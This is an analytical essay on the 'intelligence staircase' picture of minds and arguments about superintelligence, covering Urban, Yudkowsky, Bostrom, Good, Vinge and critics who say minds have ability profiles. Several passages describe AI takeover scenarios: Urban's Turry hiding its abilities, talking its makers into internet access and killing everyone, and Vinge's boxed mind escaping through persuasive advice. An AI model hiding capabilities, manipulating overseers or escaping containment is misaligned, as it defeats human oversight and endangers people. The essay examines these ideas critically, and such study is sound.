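# The intelligence staircase: ranking minds by cognitive capacity, and what that implies about dealing with much smarter minds

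## Where the staircase comes from and what it claims

The intelligence staircase is a picture of minds on rising steps of cognitive capacity. Simple animals are near the bottom, apes are higher up, humans have a step of their own, and above humans are steps for minds that do not exist yet. Writers on artificial intelligence use it mostly to argue about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The argument is that a superintelligence would be at least as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. Chimpanzees cannot understand what humans do and have no say in how humans treat them, so humans should expect to understand a superintelligence about as little and to have about as little say in how it treats them.

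Tim Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, a two-part essay for general readers on his blog Wait But Why, made the picture popular. It spread quickly among people who worry about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, recommended the essay that June, when Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, called it a perfect primer for the layperson. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offers a narrated version of Urban's first part alongside its other course readings. (Some writers use "intelligence staircase" for something else, AI progress that comes in jumps with plateaus between them, as in the software vendor MindStudio's *What Is the Intelligence Staircase?*)

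### Urban's two drawings

Urban first drew the staircase in 2014, as a ranking of consciousness, in Wait But Why's *Religion for the Nonreligious*, an essay about self-improvement. The steps rise from a bacterium through an ant, a chicken, a monkey and a human to two aliens. The red alien, a few steps above us, would see people roughly as people see an orangutan, and its toddlers would outmatch our best scientist. The green alien, higher still, would see the red one as about as bright as a chicken and humans as pre-programmed ants. Urban sees no reason for the steps to stop. He is also certain that something exists above us and that we can understand it no better than a monkey understands our world.

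Urban used the staircase for a fairly modest purpose, to get readers to improve themselves. He wanted them to look at human pettiness from one step up, where an observer might take people for three-year-olds. He thought nobody could reach that next step, perhaps not for a million or two years. He therefore divided the human step, which covers everyone from the foolish to the wise, into four substeps and told readers to climb those.

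The drawing returned in the second part of Wait But Why's 2015 essay, where Urban describes it as a picture of "the range of biological cognitive capacity". The staircase uses a single height for both consciousness and cognitive capacity, although whether the two rise together is an open question. Urban uses the drawing to explain what a superintelligent machine would be like. His main example is a chimpanzee looking at a skyscraper. The chimpanzee can learn what humans and skyscrapers are, but it will never understand that humans built the skyscraper. To the chimpanzee, anything so huge is part of nature. It cannot build a skyscraper or conceive that anyone could. Urban attributes this to the quality of the chimpanzee's mind. Its brain lacks whatever supports complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning, so running the same brain thousands of times faster would not help.

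Urban next places a machine he calls "only slightly superintelligent" on a dark green step, two above the human one. Its lead over us would be as large as our lead over the chimpanzee, and we could not understand what it does even if it tried to explain. A machine on the second-highest step would be to us as we are to ants, and could spend years trying to teach us the simplest part of what it knows without succeeding. The superintelligence that worries Urban is far above any step in the drawing. He imagines a self-improving machine that takes years to climb from the chimpanzee's step to the next, perhaps hours per step once it is two above us, and climbs four steps every second once it is ten above us.

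He concludes from this that humans cannot know what such a machine will do, and that any human attempt to contain it is laughable. He compares people who plan to unplug it to a spider that plans to starve a human by withholding the web it assumes the human needs to catch food.

In a footnote, Urban concedes that he placed the animals on the staircase without numerical data and that their positions are only a general ballpark. That would be fine if the staircase were just an illustration, but his argument depends on the size of the steps. His conclusion that a machine two steps above humans would try in vain to explain itself to us follows only if "two steps" is a definite distance, equal to the distance from chimpanzee to human.

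### Earlier scales

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn at length about superintelligent machines, had drawn a similar picture in 2008. His essay *My Childhood Role Model* starts with the everyday scale of intelligence, a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky finds this scale parochial, because people only deal with other people. On his own line, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues to the right. The village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, and he remarks that a chimpanzee could not tell them apart.

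Yudkowsky contrasts this with a line that some academics seem to have in mind, on which mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot, average human, college professor and Einstein are evenly spaced. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed with Yudkowsky's diagram and told him that Einstein should be way off on the right.

It is not obvious that the two men were measuring the same thing. Yudkowsky's distances are distances "in the space of brain designs", and his evidence is anatomical: Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Someone could accept that and still hold that Einstein's achievements lie enormously far from the village idiot's. To get from closeness in design to closeness in ability, one needs the further premise that small changes in design make small changes in what a mind can do, and the usual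 moral of the chimpanzee comparison is the opposite one. The anatomical list is also weaker than it looks, since chimpanzees have all three of those structures too. What the line needs is a measure of how much the designs differ, and Yudkowsky offers none. (He later came back to the line and claimed that the progress of AI had borne it out.)

The spacing matters because people have read it as a forecast. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates this with invented dates. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and of Einstein on 2 January. On the evenly spaced line, going from an average person to Einstein would take years. The forecast also assumes that machines move along the same line as animals at a fairly steady pace.

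Both pictures have a much older relative in the ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*. Its clearest early statement is at the start of Book VIII of Aristotle's *History of Animals*. Aristotle set animals above plants because they move and sense, and animals that bear live young above those that lay eggs. Medieval thinkers extended the ladder from minerals at the bottom to angels and God at the top, so it already had room above humans. An illustration to Ramon Llull's *Ladder of Ascent and Descent of the Mind* (1305) shows it as an actual staircase. The standard history of the idea is Arthur Lovejoy's *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). In 1969 Hodos and Campbell complained that comparative psychologists, who study behaviour across species, were still arranging living animals on such a scale long after Darwin. The textbook writer Russ Dewey explains their main point, which is that cats didn't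 descend from rats, or humans from chimpanzees, so there is no reason to expect that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat. Greenberg, defending the field, answered that a modified ladder, built on levels of complexity, is still useful. The point about descent is clearly right, but things can be ranked without descending from one another, as cars can be ranked by top speed. The objection removes a reason to expect minds to form a single series, but they may still form one.

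### Five claims in one picture

The staircase puts several claims in front of a reader at once. It helps to give them names.

- Order: all minds can stand in one ranking, from less to more intelligent.
- Spacing: the distances between the steps are known, at least roughly, and the whole human range is narrow compared with the distance from humans to other animals.
- Room above: minds far more capable than any human are possible.
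- Incomprehension: a mind on a high step is beyond the understanding of a mind on a low one, even with patient explanation.
- Dominance: where a higher mind and a lower mind want different things, the higher one gets its way.

Each of the five claims can be true while the next one on the list is false, so it is risky to accept or reject them as a group. Yet people who find the picture persuasive tend to accept all five, and people who dislike it often attack one and assume the rest are wrong too.

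In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use the term "linear model" for the claim that all minds can be ranked in a single order. They find this claim throughout the literature on AI and reject it. But even if they are wrong, a ranking of minds would not show how far apart the minds are. Geologists, for example, rank minerals on the Mohs scale by which one scratches which. Diamond, at 10, scratches corundum, at 9, which scratches topaz, at 8. This ranking is correct, but it doesn't show that the step from corundum to diamond is far larger than the step from topaz to corundum.

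Even if Einstein and the village idiot are close together on the scale and the mouse is far below them, humans could still be near the ceiling. Sprint times have excellent units, and the best sprinters finish within hundredths of a second of each other, but this doesn't imply that anyone could run a hundred metres in three seconds. The claim that minds could be much smarter than ours needs a separate argument. Yudkowsky fills the right-hand side of his line with planet-sized computers from science fiction, and admits that this is generalising from fictional evidence. His better argument is that the human brain is poorly suited to science. Evolution shaped it for chasing deer and arguing over who gets the meat, and it needs trillions of synapses at full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. This does show that far better arithmetic is possible, and pocket calculators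 have long since achieved it. It only suggests the same for other kinds of thinking, and how strongly depends on whether they resemble arithmetic in the relevant way.

A mind could be far more capable than ours and still be one we can understand. If it thought exactly as a person does, only a million times faster, it would by Urban's reckoning do a decade of human work in five minutes, yet a person could follow each of its thoughts, given time. A mind might also be opaque in its details but fairly clear in outline. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the chimpanzee is the wrong model for our ignorance, because humans can use physics, game theory and evolutionary theory to say something about any future mind. For instance, its resources will be finite, so different patterns within it will probably compete for them. Chimpanzees have no comparable understanding of human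 politics. The argument leaves open how much such general knowledge would help someone who has to deal with a particular machine.

Finally, a mind that we cannot understand would not necessarily dominate us. It could have thoughts that no human could ever grasp but no means of acting on them, or no wish that conflicts with ours. The chimpanzee comparison hides this because humans have both the better minds and the rifles and bulldozers. The post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that this is a single example, and offers chimpanzees and leopards as another. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, so the staircase implies that they should be at least somewhat in charge, but they do not run the lives of leopards as humans run the lives of chimpanzees.

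Humans could also lose to a mind they understand quite well, if Urban's reasoning is right. He illustrates dominance with a story about Turry, an AI that writes greeting notes and ends by killing everyone. Turry hides its abilities, talks its makers into an hour of internet access, tricks people into sending DNA to laboratories, and releases poison gas from tiny robots. The science is fanciful, but any reader can follow the plan. Urban says a real superintelligence would think of something better. He still expects it to protect itself and gather resources, even though he has just declared it impossible to predict what a mind far above ours would do. He bases this expectation on ordinary reasoning about what helps an agent reach a goal.

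Order can fail even while dominance holds. A machine that was far better than people at some things and far worse at others might have no place on any staircase, but it could still win a conflict that depended on its strengths. Critics who show that intelligence is not a single quantity have therefore not shown that there is no reason to worry.

### What a scale with a unit looks like

The claim about spacing sounds most like measurement, so it matters what kind of scale it would require. An ordinal scale gives only the order of things, as places in a race do: first beats second and second beats third, whatever the gaps. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. In degrees Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 is the same change in temperature as going from 70 to 80.

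The two differ in whether the numbers can be replaced by any others that keep the order, without losing information. On an ordinal scale, they can. Suppose a series of ever-better machines, built one a year, scores 1, 2, 4 and 8. That looks like exponential growth. If we relabel the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, the order stays the same but the growth becomes linear. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that talk of intelligence growing exponentially makes no sense unless minds can be put in an order. Such talk also requires more than an order, because the same order fits both exponential and linear growth.

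Chess has a scale that passes the test. Players carry an Elo rating, a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other. With one point for a win, half for a draw and none for a loss, a player rated *d* points below the opponent has, per game,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

Equal players have *d* = 0 and expect half a point each. A player rated 100 points below their opponent expects 0.36 points, whether the ratings are 1,400 and 1,500 or 2,700 and 2,800, so equal intervals on the scale represent equal handicaps. Because the formula uses only differences, adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would not change any expected score, and it is meaningless to call a player rated 3,000 "twice as good" as one rated 1,500.

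The formula can also be tested. Dividing the weaker player's expected score by the stronger player's gives 10^(−*d*/400), so every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. If Anna is expected to score one point for every ten of Boris's, and Boris one for every ten of Clara's, then Anna should score about one for every hundred of Clara's. Anna and Clara can check this by playing each other. If such predictions kept failing, the results would show that a single number per player is a bad summary of chess strength.

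A human champion rated 2,837 is 863 points below a chess program rated 3,700. Dividing that gap by 400 gives about 2.16, and ten to that power is about 144, so the champion's expected score is 1/145, or roughly 0.7%. Over a thousand games, that comes to about seven points, for example from 14 draws and 986 losses.

The 0.7% figure shows how the scale works, but it is only a rough estimate of how the champion would do, though nobody doubts that the program would win. Human ratings come mostly from games between humans, and program ratings from games between programs. The results determine the rating differences within each pool, but the zero point is set by convention. Subtracting a rating in one pool from a rating in the other is therefore meaningful only if humans and programs have played enough games against each other to link the two pools.

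The staircase has no unit, no formula that turns a difference in steps into a prediction, and no result that would show a step to be in the wrong place. One could redraw it with the chimpanzee just below the human and the dark green machine far above, or with the chimpanzee far below and the machine just above, and Urban's footnote would apply equally well to both drawings. To give the staircase a unit, someone would have to find a contest that ants, chimpanzees, people and machines can all enter, and show that a single number for each of them predicts the outcome.

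## The case that a much smarter mind would be beyond us

Most writers who use the staircase to argue about superintelligence have not tried to define a unit for its steps. They argue that machines could improve in ways that brains cannot, and that the history of humans and chimpanzees shows what to expect from living alongside smarter minds. These arguments don't depend on the exact height of a step, but they do rely on assumptions that the drawing doesn't show.

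### Good's explosion and Vinge's dog

The worry is about as old as computers. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that at some stage we should expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012).

The mathematician Irving John Good (1962) proposed a mechanism that starts with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, but that a baby Newton or better would cost only a small percentage more than that. Yudkowsky made the same claim about spacing 46 years later. Good would then educate the machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

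In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

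Good's definition requires a machine that beats people at everything, but his argument uses only its skill at designing machines, so a machine with that skill and few others could also start the process. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine beats its designers by some amount, the second beats the first by half that amount, the third beats the second by a quarter of it, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, but none ever reaches twice the first machine's lead over its designers, so there is no explosion.

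Good was hopeful about such a machine. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that a machine much smarter than humans would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He expected a change as large as the one from the lower animals to humans. Animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection does, because they have to try things in the world. Humans can try things in their heads, which makes them thousands of times faster at many problems. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations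 faster still.

That comparison does try to say what a step on the staircase consists of, but its two halves don't quite match, because trying things in the head was a new method and doing it faster is not. Vinge himself called a mind that only thinks faster than ours "weakly superhuman" and doubted that such a mind was the right model for what would follow. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog.

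Vinge still thought weak superhumanity would be enough to defeat us. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines physically or building rules into them, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. In reply, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. The prisoner could spend weeks choosing each word, but the masters would still answer at their own pace. After ten years of thought, the prisoner would have had only five minutes of conversation from which to learn what persuades them. Whether the prisoner would escape therefore depends on how far thinking can replace evidence.

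He objected to built-in rules for a reason unrelated to the machine's intelligence. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition among humans would favour the dangerous machines.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that gave the argument its standard form, separates three ways in which a mind could greatly exceed ours.

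A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, mentions that it might cope by being very tiny or by living in a virtual world.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and its overall performance far exceeds that of any existing group. It does best on tasks that can be divided into parts, such as searching a million documents for a name. Finding a single idea that explains all those documents may not be divisible at all. A collective superintelligence can improve by adding members or organising them better.

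A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. It needn't be faster or better at what humans already do well. The staircase depicts this form of superintelligence, since humans could not understand Urban's dark green machine even if it explained itself slowly.

People who argue that a mind's quality is separate from its speed usually cite Vinge's dog, or Urban's chimpanzee, which would not plan a skyscraper even if its brain ran thousands of times faster. This argument assumes that the animal has no chance at all of forming the idea. Suppose instead that a mind has a one-in-a-million chance per day of hitting on a certain idea. On average it will need a million days, or about 2,700 years. At a thousand times the speed, it will need less than three years. Enough speed therefore makes up for any handicap, unless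 the chance is exactly zero because the mind cannot form the idea.

A dog very plausibly has zero chance of understanding geometry. It is much less clear which ideas, if any, are that far beyond a human being, who has language, paper and other people to work with. One rival of the staircase denies that there are any. The animal comparison shows that speed cannot close some gaps, but not whether there is such a gap directly above us. Vinge also added a qualification that people tend to forget when they repeat the example. If someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it fast, we might see something different. So what a mind can do with extra time depends on its wiring.

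Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two. A fast mind with an ordinary human range of ideas could use its extra centuries to design a better mind, which is Good's argument again. The distinction among the forms therefore matters less for who ends up in control, though it still affects whether we could follow what the first such machine was doing.

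### Why there should be room above us

The argument that minds far better than ours are possible begins with evolution. Bostrom suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Our ancestors' brains improved gradually. Once some were good enough for farming, writing and machines, civilisation developed within a few thousand years, too quickly for evolution to improve them much further. So we should expect our intelligence to be close to the minimum that a civilisation requires.

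If that is right, it removes a reason to think of humans as the peak. It doesn't show that the peak is far away, because the minimum intelligence needed for a civilisation might be close to the maximum possible for any mind. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a fable from 2025, a chess player called Mr. Humman believes something like this about his game. He argues that the most important lessons come first. Once you know how to attack two pieces at once with a knight, you can't learn it again, so an opponent who has played three times as many games may be only a tenth better. He is right that lessons give diminishing returns, but in chess they plainly don't run out at the human level, since programs now have ratings hundreds of points above the human champion's. To say the same of thinking in general, we would need to know what limits human brains and whether it would limit machines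 too.

Bostrom's book answers with a list of physical differences, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. The main figures are these:

| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one element | about 200 cycles per second (a neuron) | about 2 billion cycles per second (a microprocessor) |
| Speed of internal signals | at most 120 metres per second | 300 million metres per second (light) |
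| Largest size at which a signal can cross and return in 10 milliseconds | 0.11 cubic metres | about the size of a dwarf planet |
| Number of elements | somewhat under 100 billion neurons | can grow up to very high physical limits |
| Working memory | four or five chunks of information | larger, though the two are hard to compare |

The first row shows a ten-million-fold difference. It matters most for problems whose steps must be done in order. Anything a brain does in under a second can use at most about a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain has to do many things at once.

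The third row follows from the second. A round trip in 10 milliseconds leaves 5 for each direction, and in that time a signal at 120 metres per second travels 60 centimetres. A ball 60 centimetres across has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, or 110 litres. A human brain is about 1.3 litres, so by this standard signal speed is not what limits its size. The skull and the energy supply are more immediate limits, and Bostrom also mentions cooling and the time a brain takes to develop.

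Brain size is also an unreliable guide to ability. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains, but sperm whale brains are five times the size of human brains. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* compares a honeybee, which navigates mazes and landscapes about as well as mammals do, with an elephant, whose brain is five million times larger. Signals take more than a hundred times as long to cross the elephant's brain. The article concludes that physics may well prevent human brains from evolving into much more powerful ones. This limit would apply only to machines with the same materials and constraints, though people sometimes cite it as an argument against superintelligence.

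Machines also have advantages unrelated to raw hardware. Anyone with enough computers can copy a program exactly, whereas a human child starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned. Copies with the same goal would avoid many of the quarrels that slow down human organisations. Bostrom suggests that a billion copies could pool their memories every hour, so that each knew what any of them had learned. This would require a shared format for memories, which the first computer emulations of human brains would not have. People can also edit software. A researcher could add neurons to one area of an emulated brain and see what changed, which would be very hard to do with a living person.

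The most interesting item on the list concerns quality. Seeing feels easier than solving a geometry problem, even though it takes far more computation. Bostrom's explanation is that evolution gave us dedicated machinery for vision, while we do geometry with clumsier general-purpose thinking. A machine could have dedicated machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy. It might then see the flaw in a bridge design as effortlessly as we see that a cup is about to fall off a table. I think this is the right place to look for ways a mind could surpass ours, although nobody knows how much of engineering dedicated machinery could make easy.

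*How smart could a superintelligence get?* has a more cautious calculation of speed. The page belongs to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Their figures are a billion or more switches per second for a transistor and about a hundred firings per second for a neuron. They then allow a thousand transistor steps, one after another, for the work of a single firing. That gives

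1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000.

At 10,000 times human speed, a machine would do 27 years of thinking in a day. This calculation considers only how quickly the steps could follow one another and leaves out how many transistors have to work at once. Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no consensus on how many it takes to simulate a neuron's "choice" to fire. They offer the 10,000-fold figure as a lower bound on what physics allows, once someone has found the right computations to run.

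The amount of hardware needed to run a mind is also very uncertain. Sotala, in a survey of the advantages of digital minds, cites an estimate that an uploaded human mind would need between 10^18 and 10^25 arithmetic operations per second, a ten-million-fold range. But he points out that whatever the requirement, a digital mind that meets it can move to better hardware, while a human cannot drastically upgrade their brain.

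The physical case that minds could exceed ours in speed and number is very strong. Nothing in the table suggests that thinking is limited to the speed of neurons or to one copy of a mind per brain. The case that minds could exceed ours in quality is weaker because no physical constant measures quality, so proponents rely mainly on the comparison with chimpanzees.

### The argument from the chimpanzee

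Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short piece that shares its title with the later book, attributes humanity's dominant position to our brains, since our muscles and teeth are nothing special. Our brains don't look very special either. According to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains, with no extra module for engineering. The most obvious difference is that ours are three or four times larger. The reference entry *general intelligence*, on the forum LessWrong, adds that the two species share about 95% of their DNA. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

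The difference in results is enormous. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* that humans have won all 77 of the Nobel Prizes in Chemistry awarded to individuals over the last thirty years, and chimpanzees none. The fate of chimpanzees also depends more on humans than on chimpanzees, and Bostrom says the same of gorillas. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A fairly small biological difference separates humans from chimpanzees.
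2. That difference gave humans control over what happens to chimpanzees.
3. Machines could exceed humans by at least as much.
4. So machines that did would control what happens to humans.

The first two statements are hard to deny, and the physical advantages above support the third. But the conclusion doesn't follow without further premises.

One assumption in this argument is that humans are more powerful than chimpanzees because of a difference between individual minds. Perhaps the difference in power came mostly from culture, the knowledge that humans accumulate over generations. A lone human in a forest doesn't control the fate of chimpanzees. Bostrom answers one version of this objection, that human power depends on a giant network of minds, by pointing out that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers still do things no other animal can. This shows that humans don't need a large society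 to surpass chimpanzees. But even a small band inherits a language and a stock of techniques, so the example doesn't separate what individual brains contribute from what culture does.

Vinding denies another premise, that a gap above us would resemble the gap below us. He thinks humans differ from chimpanzees in having symbolic language and a culture that accumulates, and he calls this a step from zero to one, which nobody can take a second time. A machine might use language far better than we do, but it couldn't be the first to acquire it, as our ancestors were.

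If the small biological difference between chimpanzees and humans had large effects because it took human ancestors past a critical threshold, an equally small difference further up the staircase might have no such effects. So anyone who extrapolates from the size of the biological gap has to assume either that there was no threshold between chimpanzees and humans, or that there is another one ahead.

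Yudkowsky and Soares think humans probably did cross a threshold, and they compare it to the one in a nuclear chain reaction. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron releases. With *k* = 0.99, a single neutron starts a chain that yields about 100 neutrons in total and then dies out. With *k* = 1.01, the chain keeps growing, and after a thousand generations there are about 21,000 neutrons for each one at the start. The physics is the same in both cases, but the second has slightly more uranium.

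One can take the comparison a step further than they do by raising *k* by the same amount again, to 1.03. This produces no new kind of change, because the reaction was already running away, which is Vinding's point. But after a thousand generations there are about seven trillion neutrons for each one at the start, over 300 million times as many as with *k* = 1.01. (In practice the uranium would run out first.) So a second step can make a huge difference without a second threshold, provided that growth builds on itself for long enough.

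A machine civilisation that accumulates knowledge much faster than ours could come to dominate us even if it thinks in a way we would recognise. Faster accumulation isn't obviously enough to support the staircase's other claim, that we couldn't understand such a mind. That claim seems to need another change in kind, and the chimpanzee comparison doesn't show where one would occur.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know what the human threshold was. It may have been communication, or abstract concepts that made communication worth having, or several abilities that all had to become good enough together. They say language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start, but they suggest other candidates, such as long-term memory or the point at which AIs can build smarter AIs. They argue that because nobody knows where the thresholds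 are, nobody can tell how close a current system is to one.

Their book argues that superintelligent machines would pursue ends nobody intended, that they would do better by taking resources humans need to live, and that they would be able to build their own infrastructure and make the planet uninhabitable. This argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. Its only assumption about intelligence is that AIs keep getting better at "predicting and steering the world" until they surpass us, whether quickly or slowly. Thresholds only make it more urgent to act early.

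Bostrom himself emphasises one disanalogy, which is that humans get to make the first move. Chimpanzees had no part in designing humans, whereas people will design at least the first of these machines and can try to influence their goals. How reassuring this is depends on how well people can do that, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't do it with present methods.

### Whether the argument needs a single scale

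Critics such as the computer scientist Ernest Davis often object that this argument treats intelligence as one quantity, of which machines will have more and more. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it isn't one quantity, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans still far surpass chimpanzees.

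*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the idea of a scale more directly. It points out that humans do better than chimpanzees, cows and fish on both the verbal and math parts of the SAT, the American college admission test, so no way of weighting the two parts would put the chimpanzee ahead. But humans wrote the SAT for humans, so it measures little of what other animals are good at.

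Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by what it achieves. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* compares it to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but all produce motion. Similarly, two minds could work quite differently and both be good at predicting and steering events.

Yudkowsky and Soares think some minds are more general than others. The chess computer Deep Blue could only play chess, while a variant of the first program to master Go also excelled at chess and Atari video games. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* illustrates the difference with two women who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop. Beth studies the map, so she can also find her way to places she has never been, avoid traffic or plan the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they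 cannot turn this into a formal measure. Ranking minds by generality also would not rank them on every task, since Alice may well be faster on the routes she knows.

They argue that a machine doesn't have to lead in everything, because strong superiority in "one or two dimensions" may be enough for a decisive advantage. The abilities they have in mind include scientific discovery, technological development, social manipulation and strategic planning. This is a good reply to the objection that minds can't be ranked on a single scale, because the claim that a machine could dominate us no longer depends on such a ranking. But machines have been far better than people at chess for decades without gaining power over anyone, so the argument needs to specify which abilities decide a conflict and why.

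Yudkowsky and Soares give the historical example of the Spanish conquistadors, who overcame much larger societies with what the two describe as relatively small advantages in science, technology and strategic planning. The example supports the view that a lead in a few abilities can be decisive. But it also weakens the argument from the chimpanzee, because the conquistadors had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered and were no more intelligent individually.

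## The case that minds have profiles, not ranks

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that intelligence is not one quantity, but think this barely changes the danger. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the concession matters more. In their view, a mind has an ability profile, a long list of separate strengths and weaknesses, and no fact about minds determines how to turn that list into a rank. If they are right, the first of the staircase's five claims is false, because minds have no single order.

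### Why every total is one of many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. People who believe in a ranking use very similar definitions, so the disagreement is not about what the word means.

To get a single score from the definition, someone has to list the types of task, decide how much each counts, measure how well a mind does at each and combine the results. They could take a plain average, or use a formula that gives a low total to any mind that is very bad at something important. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't deny that this can be done. They object that if one such model, Model X, gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

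Two abilities are enough to show the problem. Minds A, B and C have these scores, and the last two columns give their totals under two sets of weights:

| Mind | First ability | Second ability | Total at 0.7 and 0.3 | Total at 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 8.8 | 7.2 |

Suppose mind A scores 9 on one ability and 2 on another, while mind B scores 5 on both. If we rank them by weighted average, A wins when the first ability's weight is above 3/7 and B wins when it is below, so the ranking depends on the choice of weights. Counting every ability equally does not solve this, because someone still has to decide what counts as one ability. With equal weights, A wins by 5.5 to 5. But suppose a psychologist splits the second ability into two, and A scores 2 and B scores 5 on each. Each of the three abilities now gets a third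 of the weight, and B wins by 5 to about 4.3 even though neither mind has changed.

C is better than A and B at both abilities, so it ranks first under any positive weights. Ranking by this kind of dominance requires much weaker assumptions than ranking by a weighted total. A total assumes that a point means the same amount in both columns, while dominance only requires an ordinal scale for each ability. C would still rank first if we changed the scores in a column but kept their order.

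The weights could be based on the tasks that matter to people, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that these are a tiny and self-serving sample. Humans cannot sense electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of a star. They argue that marking down a language model because it does nothing in a desert without a power source would be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by what dolphins can do. The deep-sea example is weaker than the echolocation one, because a person on the sea floor fails for lack of air, which is little evidence about the person's mind. Echolocation is a better example because interpreting echoes is a feat of information processing that bats perform and we don't.

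The weights would hardly matter if one underlying capacity drove performance at everything, because abilities would then rise and fall together and almost any weighting would give the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists. They follow the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that evolution prepared humans for particular intellectual operations rather than for thinking in general. For instance, finding the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is not clear why this ability should be grouped with solving verbal puzzles. The question is partly empirical, and test data from humans, animals and AI models bear on it. The weighting argument alone shows only that rankings could depend on the weights, not how often they do.

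### Squirrels, savants and strange minds

The technology writer Kevin Kelly defended a similar view in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website, The Technium. He complains that people treat intelligence like loudness, as if one could keep turning it up from a small animal to a genius and beyond. He challenges them to rank eight animals, including a gorilla, a parrot, an octopus and a squirrel, from least to most intelligent. Zoologists have measures for many kinds of thinking, but no single measure that would produce this ranking. Kelly says a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

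Kelly's list suits his purpose because it leaves out the animals that people find easy to place. If we add an ant and a human, most people will readily put the ant last and the human first, but they still won't know where to put the octopus. The list is good evidence that some pairs of minds can't be ranked, but weaker evidence that no pair can be.

To describe machines, Chilson and Schwitzgebel borrow the philosopher Susan Schneider's concept of a savant system, which exceeds humans in at least one ability and falls short of ordinary human competence in others. Her examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are much less narrow than a chess program and already surpass people in several ways, but fail at things that most adults find easy. She says that to make one match a normal human, its makers would have to improve some of its abilities and have others "dumbed down". Examples of specific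 failures go out of date quickly, but her point holds as long as the profile of abilities stays uneven.

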